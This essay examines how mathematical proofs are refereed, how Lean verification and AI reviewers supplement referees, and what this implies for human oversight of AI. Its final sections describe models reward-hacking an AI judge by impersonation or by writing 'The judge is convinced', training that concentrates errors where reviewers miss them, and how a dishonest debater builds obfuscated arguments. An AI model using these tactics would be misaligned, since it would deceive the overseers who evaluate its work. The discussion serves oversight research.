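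The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees tested specific assertions, found them essentially correct every time, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But they could not check everything, and were reportedly "99% certain" that the proof was correct. In a letter quoted in an account published by the National Academies, the editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy" and would never be able to certify the proof.

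The editors had good reason to be careful. In 1993 Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a 100-page proof of the Kepler conjecture in another journal, and mathematicians soon found errors in it. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that his full proof did not appear until nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* also adopted a new policy for proofs that rely on computers, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors.

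Spot checks alone can't justify 99 percent certainty about a proof like this. Suppose the referees had checked 300 inequalities at random and found no mistakes. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, up to 1 percent of the inequalities could still be false. A later version of the proof relies on nearly a thousand of them, so about ten could be false, and a single false inequality might let a counterexample through. The referees' confidence must have come mostly from understanding why the approach should work.

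The referees were right about the theorem, but the proof had a significant gap. Hales had assumed that certain regions were simple polygons and claimed that this involved no loss of generality. When his team rewrote the proof in more detail, they found that this claim needed about thirteen more pages of argument. Mathematicians make such claims constantly, and readers are used to accepting them. We don't know whether any of the twelve referees looked closely at this step, but Cambridge University Press reports in a blog post that the parts they did check contained no errors.

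Hales found the delay so frustrating that in 2003 he launched a project to prove the conjecture in proof assistants. The project finished in 2014, after an estimated twenty person-years of work. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report correcting hundreds of small errors. They say the most significant error was in what they call the main estimate, which involves the polygons. They note that they can't certify that the original proof is free of errors, because they formalized a rewritten version.

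The project also had to divide the work, but it specified how the parts fit together much more strictly than a panel does. In the proof assistant HOL Light, the team proved that the conjecture follows from two further statements, a long list of inequalities and a classification of graphs. They proved the classification in a different program, Isabelle, and the inequalities in separate sessions. Anyone could therefore read exactly what each part assumed about the others. People still had to confirm that the classification proved in Isabelle was the one the HOL Light proof needed, but this is a far smaller job than reading both proofs.

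A panel can also make its checks more independent by repeating a calculation from scratch. Ferguson did many of the Kepler calculations with 137,000 lines of his own code, entirely separate from Hales's programs, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the other. In 1989, after a search that took about 2,000 hours on a supercomputer, Clement Lam concluded that there is no projective plane of order ten, which would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every two points lie on exactly one line. But Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, writes that nobody had independently verified the result by then, and that Lam refused to call it a proof because programming mistakes are so easy to make.

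### One chapter each for Wiles's proof

A panel can avoid exhaustion by giving each member less to read. In *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), Simon Singh describes how the editor Barry Mazur sent Andrew Wiles's 200-page manuscript to six referees, who each took one chapter. Nick Katz had the third. Anthropic says in its account of the theorem's history that the question that exposed a gap in the proof came two months into the checking. Wiles took another year to repair it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

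If six referees each catch 60 percent of the errors in their own chapter, together they catch 60 percent of the errors in the manuscript, the same as one person who could read all of it equally well. Dividing the manuscript helps because such a person may not exist or may not have the time. Wiles's referees had an average of only about 33 pages each, so Katz could ask about every line he didn't understand, which led him to the flaw he had missed in Wiles's lectures.

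But this case doesn't show that dividing a proof among referees is safe in general. The flaw was inside one chapter, so a single reader had everything needed to see it. An error in how two chapters fit together could have got past the referees of both. And few proofs get six leading experts as referees. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* stresses that the circumstances were exceptional, with worldwide attention on the proof.

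Mathematicians now have strong evidence that the referees did not miss another fatal flaw. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. As with the Kepler conjecture, the Lean proof followed a later, simplified version of the argument, so it confirms the theorem and the approach but not every line the referees approved.

### A case that nobody had finished

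In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions. To prove that the list is complete, mathematicians divided all the possible groups into cases and showed that only groups on the list can occur in each case.

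The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case, that of the quasithin groups, was still open. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on it but never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the case in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

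Even perfect referees would have missed this gap, because it wasn't in any of the published articles. To find it, someone had to compare the list of cases with the list of finished proofs. That takes much less time than checking the mathematics, but it wasn't any referee's job. Some mathematicians knew about the problem, and Saunders Mac Lane remarked in print in 1994 that part of the classification was still unpublished.

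The proof's size is a further difficulty. If it relied on 300 articles, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that all 300 were sound would be only 5 percent. Yet group theorists treat the classification as a theorem and use it. D'Alessandro, drawing on work by Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell, explains that they accept it despite known errors because they expect to be able to repair any errors. If specialists could repair 99 percent of the errors in the invented example, the chance that the proof had no irreparable errors would rise to 97 percent.

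This is a reasonable way to think about a theorem that many people have studied and used. But the 97 percent depends almost entirely on specialists' confidence that they can make repairs, which is hard to test. The quasithin case turned out to be provable, but filling that gap took 1,200 pages, which should make us less confident that other gaps will be easy to fill.

Mathematicians checked Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture differently. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Several teams wrote out long versions of the argument, filling in steps and correcting mistakes. A team that writes out a whole proof has to apply each result where the next part uses it, so it is likely to notice if the result doesn't fit. If three teams each independently caught 60 percent of every kind of error, together they would catch 94 percent of interface errors,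 compared with 27 percent for the panels in the table. The actual teams could read one another's notes, so they weren't fully independent. The work also took them years, and few proofs are important enough to attract even one such team.

### When there is hardly anyone to put on the panel

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture is important, but most number theorists have avoided it because its language is unfamiliar. In December 2015, leading specialists spent five days on it at the University of Oxford. Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting* reports that they came away with a few clues and no firm answers. In 2021, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the proof. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, but a special committee made the decision without him. By then, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported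 a gap at Corollary 3.12, and publication did not change most mathematicians' minds.

Several groups have since studied the gap, but they disagree about what is missing. Scholze and Stix objected that Mochizuki treats several copies of the number line as identical when they don't match. The mismatch is like exchanging dollars for euros, euros for yen and yen for dollars at supposedly exact rates and ending up with a different sum. Correcting it would add a factor so large that the final inequality could no longer prove the conjecture.

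In July 2026 a group led by Fumiharu Kato, who had spent two years trying to formalize the disputed part, published Project LANA's *Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026). They agree that the copies in Scholze and Stix's version don't match, but they don't think Mochizuki's argument has to use them that way. They read the argument as depending on a different condition, which they call "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

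Woit (2026), in the blog post *Various and Sundry*, concludes that the group found the gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had put it, and that the journal's refereeing failed. He calls this a non-expert opinion. A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, quotes passages from the report to argue that the group's diagnosis differs from Scholze and Stix's. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one of the structures the proof compares, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that there cannot be. If he is right, the problem starts in Theorem 3.11, before Corollary 3.12.

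These differences hardly matter to an editor, because all three diagnoses imply that the published argument is incomplete. They matter a great deal to anyone who wants to repair it, since a repair that satisfies Kato's group might not satisfy Joshi. They also make the agreement on the verdict harder to interpret. The three groups reject the proof for incompatible reasons, so they can't all be right about why it fails, although they at least haven't simply copied one another.

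Mochizuki does not accept that there is a gap. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, April 2026) describes first steps toward writing the theory in Lean, partly as a way to communicate it. This may help even if he never finishes, because he will have to state exactly what Corollary 3.12 uses from earlier results.

A proof of the *abc* conjecture by other means would settle whether it is true, but can't show whether Mochizuki's own argument works. *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had solved several of the biggest problems in number theory with Claude, including the *abc* conjecture.

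### Can panel members rely on one another?

Nobody on a mixed panel can check the other members' work, so each has to take most of the argument on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argued that we can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if we have good reason to think somebody else has it. Someone who refused to rely on others would end up with fewer justified beliefs.

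In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such trust depends on the other person's character. A trustworthy colleague is honest, competent and careful, and knows the limits of their own competence. These are good criteria for choosing a panel, and the last is particularly relevant to outsiders. But a panel of such people can still approve an argument with an interface error, because nobody has said they checked the interface. In the classification of finite simple groups, mathematicians trusted that somebody had the evidence for the quasithin case when nobody did. Members can reduce this risk by stating exactly which claims they have checked, so that a claim nobody has vouched for is easy to spot.

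Hardwig's advice is less useful when the experts disagree. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts. An editor could try each kind on the *abc* dispute.

| Goldman's evidence | What an editor can see in the *abc* dispute | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| How well each expert answers the other | Scholze and Stix named a step, and Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory | It takes expertise to judge whether the reply is fair |
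| How many other experts agree | Most mathematicians do not accept the proof | Many of them have not studied it |
| Qualifications, as other experts judge them | Both sides include eminent number theorists | The two sides are too evenly matched |
| Interests and biases | Mochizuki's own institute published the proof | A biased journal can still publish a correct proof |
| Past record | Both sides have proved important theorems | Success elsewhere may not carry over to a new theory |

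Goldman is right to be cautious about judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. Suppose an expert approves 90 percent of sound proofs and 30 percent of flawed ones. If we initially think a proof is as likely to be sound as flawed, one approval raises the odds that it is sound to three to one, or 75 percent. A second approval from an expert who judges independently raises them to nine to one, or 90 percent. But if the second expert would have agreed with the first regardless, the odds stay at three to one. Likewise, if a thousand mathematicians rejected Mochizuki's proof only because Scholze does, their rejections would add no evidence beyond Scholze's own opinion.

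Goldman's test of past record is probably the most useful for an editor, who can often find out whether a referee's earlier approvals held up. But most errors in proofs take years to emerge, if they ever do, so a careless referee can keep a good record for a long time.

Andersen and colleagues (2021) report that many mathematicians won't use a result in their own proofs unless they have checked it themselves or several experts say they have. Andersen and colleagues argue that this is sensible because experts check proofs in different ways, depending on what they know and how they prefer to work, so each additional expert makes it less likely that a substantial error remains. Andersen has also defended journals that use a single referee, but the two views are compatible because someone who builds years of work on a theorem has more to lose than a journal that publishes it.

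How much additional experts help depends on how much their methods differ. Suppose 20 percent of proofs contain a fatal error, and a reviewer who catches 30 percent of such errors approves a proof. The chance that the proof is flawed falls to 15 percent. If five such reviewers approve it and their misses are independent, the chance falls to 4 percent. If half of the errors are invisible to all five, it falls only to 11 percent, so the last four approvals add very little.

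A mathematician can find out whether the experts' approvals are separate evidence by asking how they checked the proof. If one tested the main lemma on examples and another derived it by a different route, their approvals are largely separate. If both accepted the lemma because it looked standard, a third expert who does the same won't help much. It would be better to find someone who has never seen the lemma and will ask for a proof of it.

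## Can proof assistants and AI reviewers replace a missing specialist?

A proof assistant won't accept a lemma just because it looks standard. Until recently, few authors could use one because people had to translate each proof by hand, which took about twenty person-years for the Kepler conjecture. AI systems can now do the translation. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that AI wrote the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

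An editor who can't find a specialist could ask for a formal proof, or have an AI model review the paper as written. A proof assistant can check the steps of a formal proof in the specialist's place, but somebody still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. AI reviewers find many errors, but an outsider may not be able to tell which of their objections are correct.

### What a proof assistant checks

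To check a theorem in Lean, someone writes the definitions, statement and proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Many of those earlier theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

Proof assistants protect very well against interface errors. In the invented proof about whole numbers above 100, the estimate held only for odd numbers. In Lean, the author would have to prove that *n* is odd each time they applied the estimate to *n*, so the probability argument would fail.

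But the kernel can't check whether the definitions and the statement mean what their author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. A number is perfect if the divisors smaller than itself add up to it, as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose someone writes this definition in Lean but forgets the condition "smaller than itself". The divisors of any *n* above 1 then include both 1 and *n*, so they add up to at least *n* + 1, and no number above 1 is perfect. Lean will accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect, and the proof is valid, but it doesn't answer the original question. An outsider could catch the mistake by trying the definition on 6, whose divisors now add up to 12.

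Other wrong statements are easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, includes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that fails to exclude zero is false. Nobody can prove it, and whoever wrote it will probably find out why.

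Lean tends to expose mistakes that make a theorem too strong. Mistakes that make it too weak are more dangerous, especially when an AI system is searching for any proof Lean will accept, because they make the proof easier.

### Who can read a formal statement?

To check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader needs to know some Lean but hardly any number theory, because the statement takes only two lines. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of additional code. Checking it requires knowing both Lean and the geometry, and people who know both may be harder to find than an ordinary referee.

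No referee ever read the full original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the company Axiom has now produced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which a reader needs to check only the 5,600 or so that contain the relevant definitions. Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification.

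According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some mistakes. If someone had defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof would still work if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that software cannot settle on its own whether a formal statement matches the informal question. To compare them mechanically, someone must first write the question in a formal language, and a person then has to judge whether that version is right. An editor could still reduce the risk of error by asking two people to formalize the question separately and using Lean to prove their versions equivalent, since a mistake would then survive only if both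 had made it.

Authors are usually the best people to read the formal statement of their own theorem. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he verifies his papers with AI and how others can do the same. If an AI system writes both the paper and the Lean code, the editor has to find another reader who knows what the definitions should mean.

Rushed formalization makes it harder for proof assistants to replace a missing specialist. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every later theorem that uses it. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes recent AI-generated projects as too large for any one person to read and check in full.

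### The Lean code in OpenAI's release

About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena, but the code doesn't always verify the paper's main theorem. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13 percent) have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had confirmed the main theorem of every manuscript with code. DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at 162.

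For example, one manuscript by OpenAI's model contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. An outsider who knew the code compiled could easily think Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

Someone also has to compile the code, which can be difficult. When Xena's author tried this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For many of OpenAI's manuscripts, nobody had completed all the recommended tests by mid-November, although he had no reason to expect failures.

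The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. We would expect this if Lean catches sign errors, but all three had the same error, so they count as only one case.

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The flawed proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that compiled, but it used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead of the ones in the written proof.

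Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had proved that solutions can blow up in finite time. An estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five. The Lean version is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the lemma.

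Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that Lemma 8.6 is false, and they accept that Lean establishes the main theorem. But a mathematician who used the lemma in another paper would be relying on something Lean had not checked. Bastounis and colleagues want referees to review such papers as carefully as any others. That seems right if people will reuse the lemmas, but a reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true doesn't need that much review.

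### Is checking enough without understanding?

DeMillo and Lipton object that an unreadable formal proof conveys only whether the theorem was verified, so a student can't learn a technique from it or apply the idea to another problem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) offers the best reply, which is that as AI-generated arguments become too difficult for experts to review informally, formal proof reduces the human task to checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem. That may be enough for an editor who lacks a specialist, although Lean can't help the editor judge whether anyone will learn from the proof.

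DeMillo and Lipton also doubt that formal proofs are as reliable as they seem. One reason is that definitions are hard to get right. Euler's formula relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

For a cube, vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, as Euler's formula requires, but for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition of a polyhedron that excluded such cases. The example supports proof assistants more than DeMillo and Lipton allow. If Euler had stated the formula in Lean for every solid with flat faces, his proof would not have compiled, because the statement is false, and he might then have discovered the hollow cube himself.

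Their other reason is that Lean, like any software, can have bugs. They report that in 2026 the kernel accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted them because it shared some of the same weaknesses. Such bugs are serious because anyone who can prove one false statement can use it to prove any other. The Lean Language Reference advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possible attempts to deceive and to check them with a stricter tool called comparator.

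Bugs in a proof assistant's kernel are probably much rarer than errors that referees miss, and they are easier to deal with. Once someone fixes a bug, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the new version, but nobody can recheck a careless referee's past reviews in the same way.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a Lean-verified result is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but believing a result because a referee approved it is also an appeal to authority. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that acceptance in mathematics is still a social process, but that by 2026 the open question was whether a formal statement had the right meaning rather than whether its proof was valid.

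### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

Most papers don't have a formal proof, and an experimental paper can't have one for its main claims. An AI reviewer can read any paper and list objections. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested twelve such systems on 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. An AI model made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy normally contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle, once in a clear and once in a blatant form. The systems also reviewed the original papers so the researchers could count false alarms.

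The table shows the share of errors that the three best systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with software that retrieves cited papers and checks calculations.

| Type of error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Claude Code with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% / 53% | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% |
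| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% |
| Mathematics | 74% / 78% | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% |
| General | 82% / 84% | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% |
| All | 71% / 77% | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% |

AI reviewers seem to have improved quickly. The best model found 21.1 percent of the errors in SPOT, a May 2025 test that used real mistakes in published papers. In FLAWS, a November 2025 test with errors inserted into machine-learning papers, the best result was 39.1 percent. The tests used different papers and errors, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better models.

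These three systems found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors. But "subtle" here means small, such as a typo, a flipped sign on a minor term or a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the text. A reviewer can often find such an error by comparing two passages, without knowing the field. The error in the First Proof solution, where "almost every" starting state was confused with "every", is much harder to find, and this test doesn't measure how often AI reviewers would catch one like it.

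The citation results suggest that AI reviewers have specialties too. With the same instructions, GPT-5.5 found 58 percent of citation errors in machine learning but only 18 percent in astrophysics, partly because more of the machine-learning errors were visible with only general knowledge of the field. The models' knowledge of that literature also seems better. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found errors at nearly the same rate across fields. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. An editor who uses an AI reviewer outside its strongest fields should therefore require it to read the cited papers.

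AI reviewers can also read every part of a paper, which few human panels do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a system that keeps a running summary as it reads. Its detection rates for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments were 10 to 18 percentage points higher than those from a simple request for a review. The rate for small errors in formulas rose only from 46 to 47 percent. A summary of earlier sections might help with interface errors, but the test didn't count those separately.

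### Can an outsider use an AI review?

An outsider's results with an AI reviewer will depend partly on the instructions they give it. When the researchers gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29 percent of the errors in astrophysics, compared with 61 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. For GPT-5.5, the detailed instructions made almost no difference in astrophysics but raised detection by 17 percentage points in machine learning.

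The outsider then has to decide which objections to believe. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to the original papers were clearly wrong. But mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics software to judge these objections, so mistakes in that software could affect both Skepthical's reviews and its score.

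Experiments in which outsiders judge AI criticisms are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from specialists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists, who each judged papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours on the task. They rated 82 to 86 percent of the AI criticisms as correct, depending on the model, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 percent for the worst.

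A second specialist independently rated 908 criticisms made by humans and AI. The two specialists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, on which agreement was 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. Kappa is still informative for someone who wants to identify the few false criticisms. If both specialists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11 percent, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other did too only about 36 percent of the time.

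If specialists disagree this much, an outsider is unlikely to do better. Kim and colleagues also found that a poor grasp of a subfield's methods was one of the main causes of incorrect AI criticisms. Outsiders have the same weakness, so these criticisms may be especially convincing to the people who most need help.

An outsider who tries to filter the criticisms could make things worse. Suppose 84 of 100 criticisms are correct and the outsider has a 70 percent chance of judging each one correctly. The outsider will keep about 59 of the correct criticisms and 5 of the false ones. The share that is correct rises from 84 to 92 percent, but the outsider has discarded about 25 real problems, one of which may be fatal.

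An outsider would do better to ask the AI reviewer for objections that anyone can check, such as a counterexample, a short calculation or a quotation from a cited paper, and to send any other objections to the author or a specialist. But if the AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, the outsider has no particular step to ask them about.

### Do AI reviewers miss the errors that AI authors make?

AI reviewers make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that about 21 percent of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 percent of those from two humans. Part of this difference may come from the study's rules, which limited AI reviewers to five criticisms but let humans write as many as they liked. Even so, the overlap suggests that a panel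 of AI reviewers raises fewer distinct points than its size implies.

In the psychology test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all eleven together found 93, so combining different systems helps. But if the best systems from each of the five developers missed errors independently, we would expect only about two errors to escape all five, and at least seven did. The experimenter had created the seven errors that all eleven systems missed by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. If AI reviewers have the same trouble with missing steps in proofs, they may overlook gaps that a specialist would question.

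None of this directly shows whether models overlook errors made by other models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* offers limited evidence, because a Claude model inserted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model inserted the machine-learning ones. With detailed instructions, all three developers' models found a larger share of the errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. The difference was 14 points for Gemini, 19 for Claude and 20 for GPT-5.5, so there is no clear sign that models are worse at finding errors from their own family. But the models inserted these errors on purpose, and a model that makes a mistake while trying to write a correct proof may later miss it for the same reason it made it.

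Checking a draft with AI before publication makes a later AI review more likely to miss the same errors, as with the papers in the MathArena scan. Suppose a model makes ten errors in a draft, then finds and corrects seven when it reviews its own work. An editor who uses the same model as a reviewer may find none of the other three, even though the model catches 70 percent of planted errors in tests. Repeating the review might not help, since running the same model three times found no additional errors in the psychology test. A model from another developer might find some of the three, and trying to prove the doubtful steps in Lean might expose others.

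## What follows for overseeing AI with panels of human experts?

Developers rely on human judgment when no software can fully check what an AI system writes. They can use that judgment in three main ways, and a different error rate matters in each.

In the most common method, experts rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rate highly. How well this works depends on how much more often raters approve sound work than flawed work. A rater who catches 30 percent of errors, like the *BMJ* reviewers, will approve about 70 percent of arguments that contain a single flaw. If the same rater approves 90 percent of sound arguments, training rewards sound arguments only slightly more often than flawed ones.

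In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge only has to recognize a flaw when a debater points to it and dismiss mistaken objections, which should be easier than finding flaws. But specialists often disagree about which AI criticisms are mistaken, and most of the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus argument still accepted it after hearing the criticism.

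A system can also split a large question into small ones that people answer separately. Its reliability then depends on how often people answer the small questions wrongly and how often they notice that the split itself is faulty. Reviewers who each checked one part of the OCB2 security proof could have answered every question correctly and still approved an insecure method.

### Errors that survive selection

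Researchers who write a journal paper seldom know which errors their referee will miss, so some of their errors are easy to see and others are not. Training an AI model on reviewers' approval changes this mixture. It makes the model less likely to repeat the kinds of errors reviewers catch, but does not discourage the kinds they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such training concentrates an AI system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument doesn't require the system to be deceiving anyone on purpose.

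Suppose a model produces 100 flawed arguments, half with visible flaws and half with hidden ones. A panel catches 98 percent of the visible flaws and 2 percent of the hidden ones, so it catches 50 percent overall. Suppose also that each round of training removes only the arguments the panel caught.

| Rounds of training | Visible flaws left | Hidden flaws left | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
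| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 49 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 | 48 | 2% |

Training has halved the number of flawed arguments, which is a benefit. But the panel now catches almost none of those that remain, although its members are as skilled as before. If a panel instead had a 50 percent chance of catching each flaw, whatever its kind, only 25 flawed arguments would be left after two rounds, and the panel would still catch half of them. Both panels would get the same score in an experiment with randomly chosen errors, so we can't predict from an average detection rate how well a panel will catch flaws once training has selected for arguments that get past it.

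Real training may leave some visible errors, but it also rewards flawed arguments that win approval, so hidden errors could become more common.

Experiments with AI judges also show that models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. When trained without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced" in its own answer. Human experts are unlikely to fall for these tricks, but they have other weaknesses that models could learn to exploit during training.

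Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI doing research might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes may never look at the file name.

They are less worried about mathematical proofs, where experts mostly agree on what is right, than about questions such as whether we can learn anything about a more capable system from a safety experiment. Proofs are a favorable case if a proof assistant checks them, but proofs that only people read are still exposed to this selection.

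### Can an opponent find the flaw?

Debate should counteract this selection, because the opposing system gains by exposing flaws that the judge would have missed. It could also save the judge a lot of work. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If an opponent points to the false step, the judge needs to check only that step.

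In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove that, in their model, a fixed number of human judgments is enough to check an argument of any length. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The theorem assumes that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could check, and can predict what those people would say. It also treats human judgment as the standard of correctness, so if all the experts share a false belief about a step, the protocol will reproduce their mistake.

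Experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people with no expertise in ten scientific and technological topics, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy in choosing between two statements rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman (2025) also reports that debate beat a single adviser, by 4 to 10 percent, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. But 58 percent is not far above guessing, and a developer would need much more accurate judges.

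Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. Taken together, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. The researchers kept only versions that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which probably made the effect larger. But a developer who trains debaters to win would also be selecting persuasive versions.

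### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent is useful only if it can find the flaw. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

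To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly rests on some false claims, but the debater doesn't know which.

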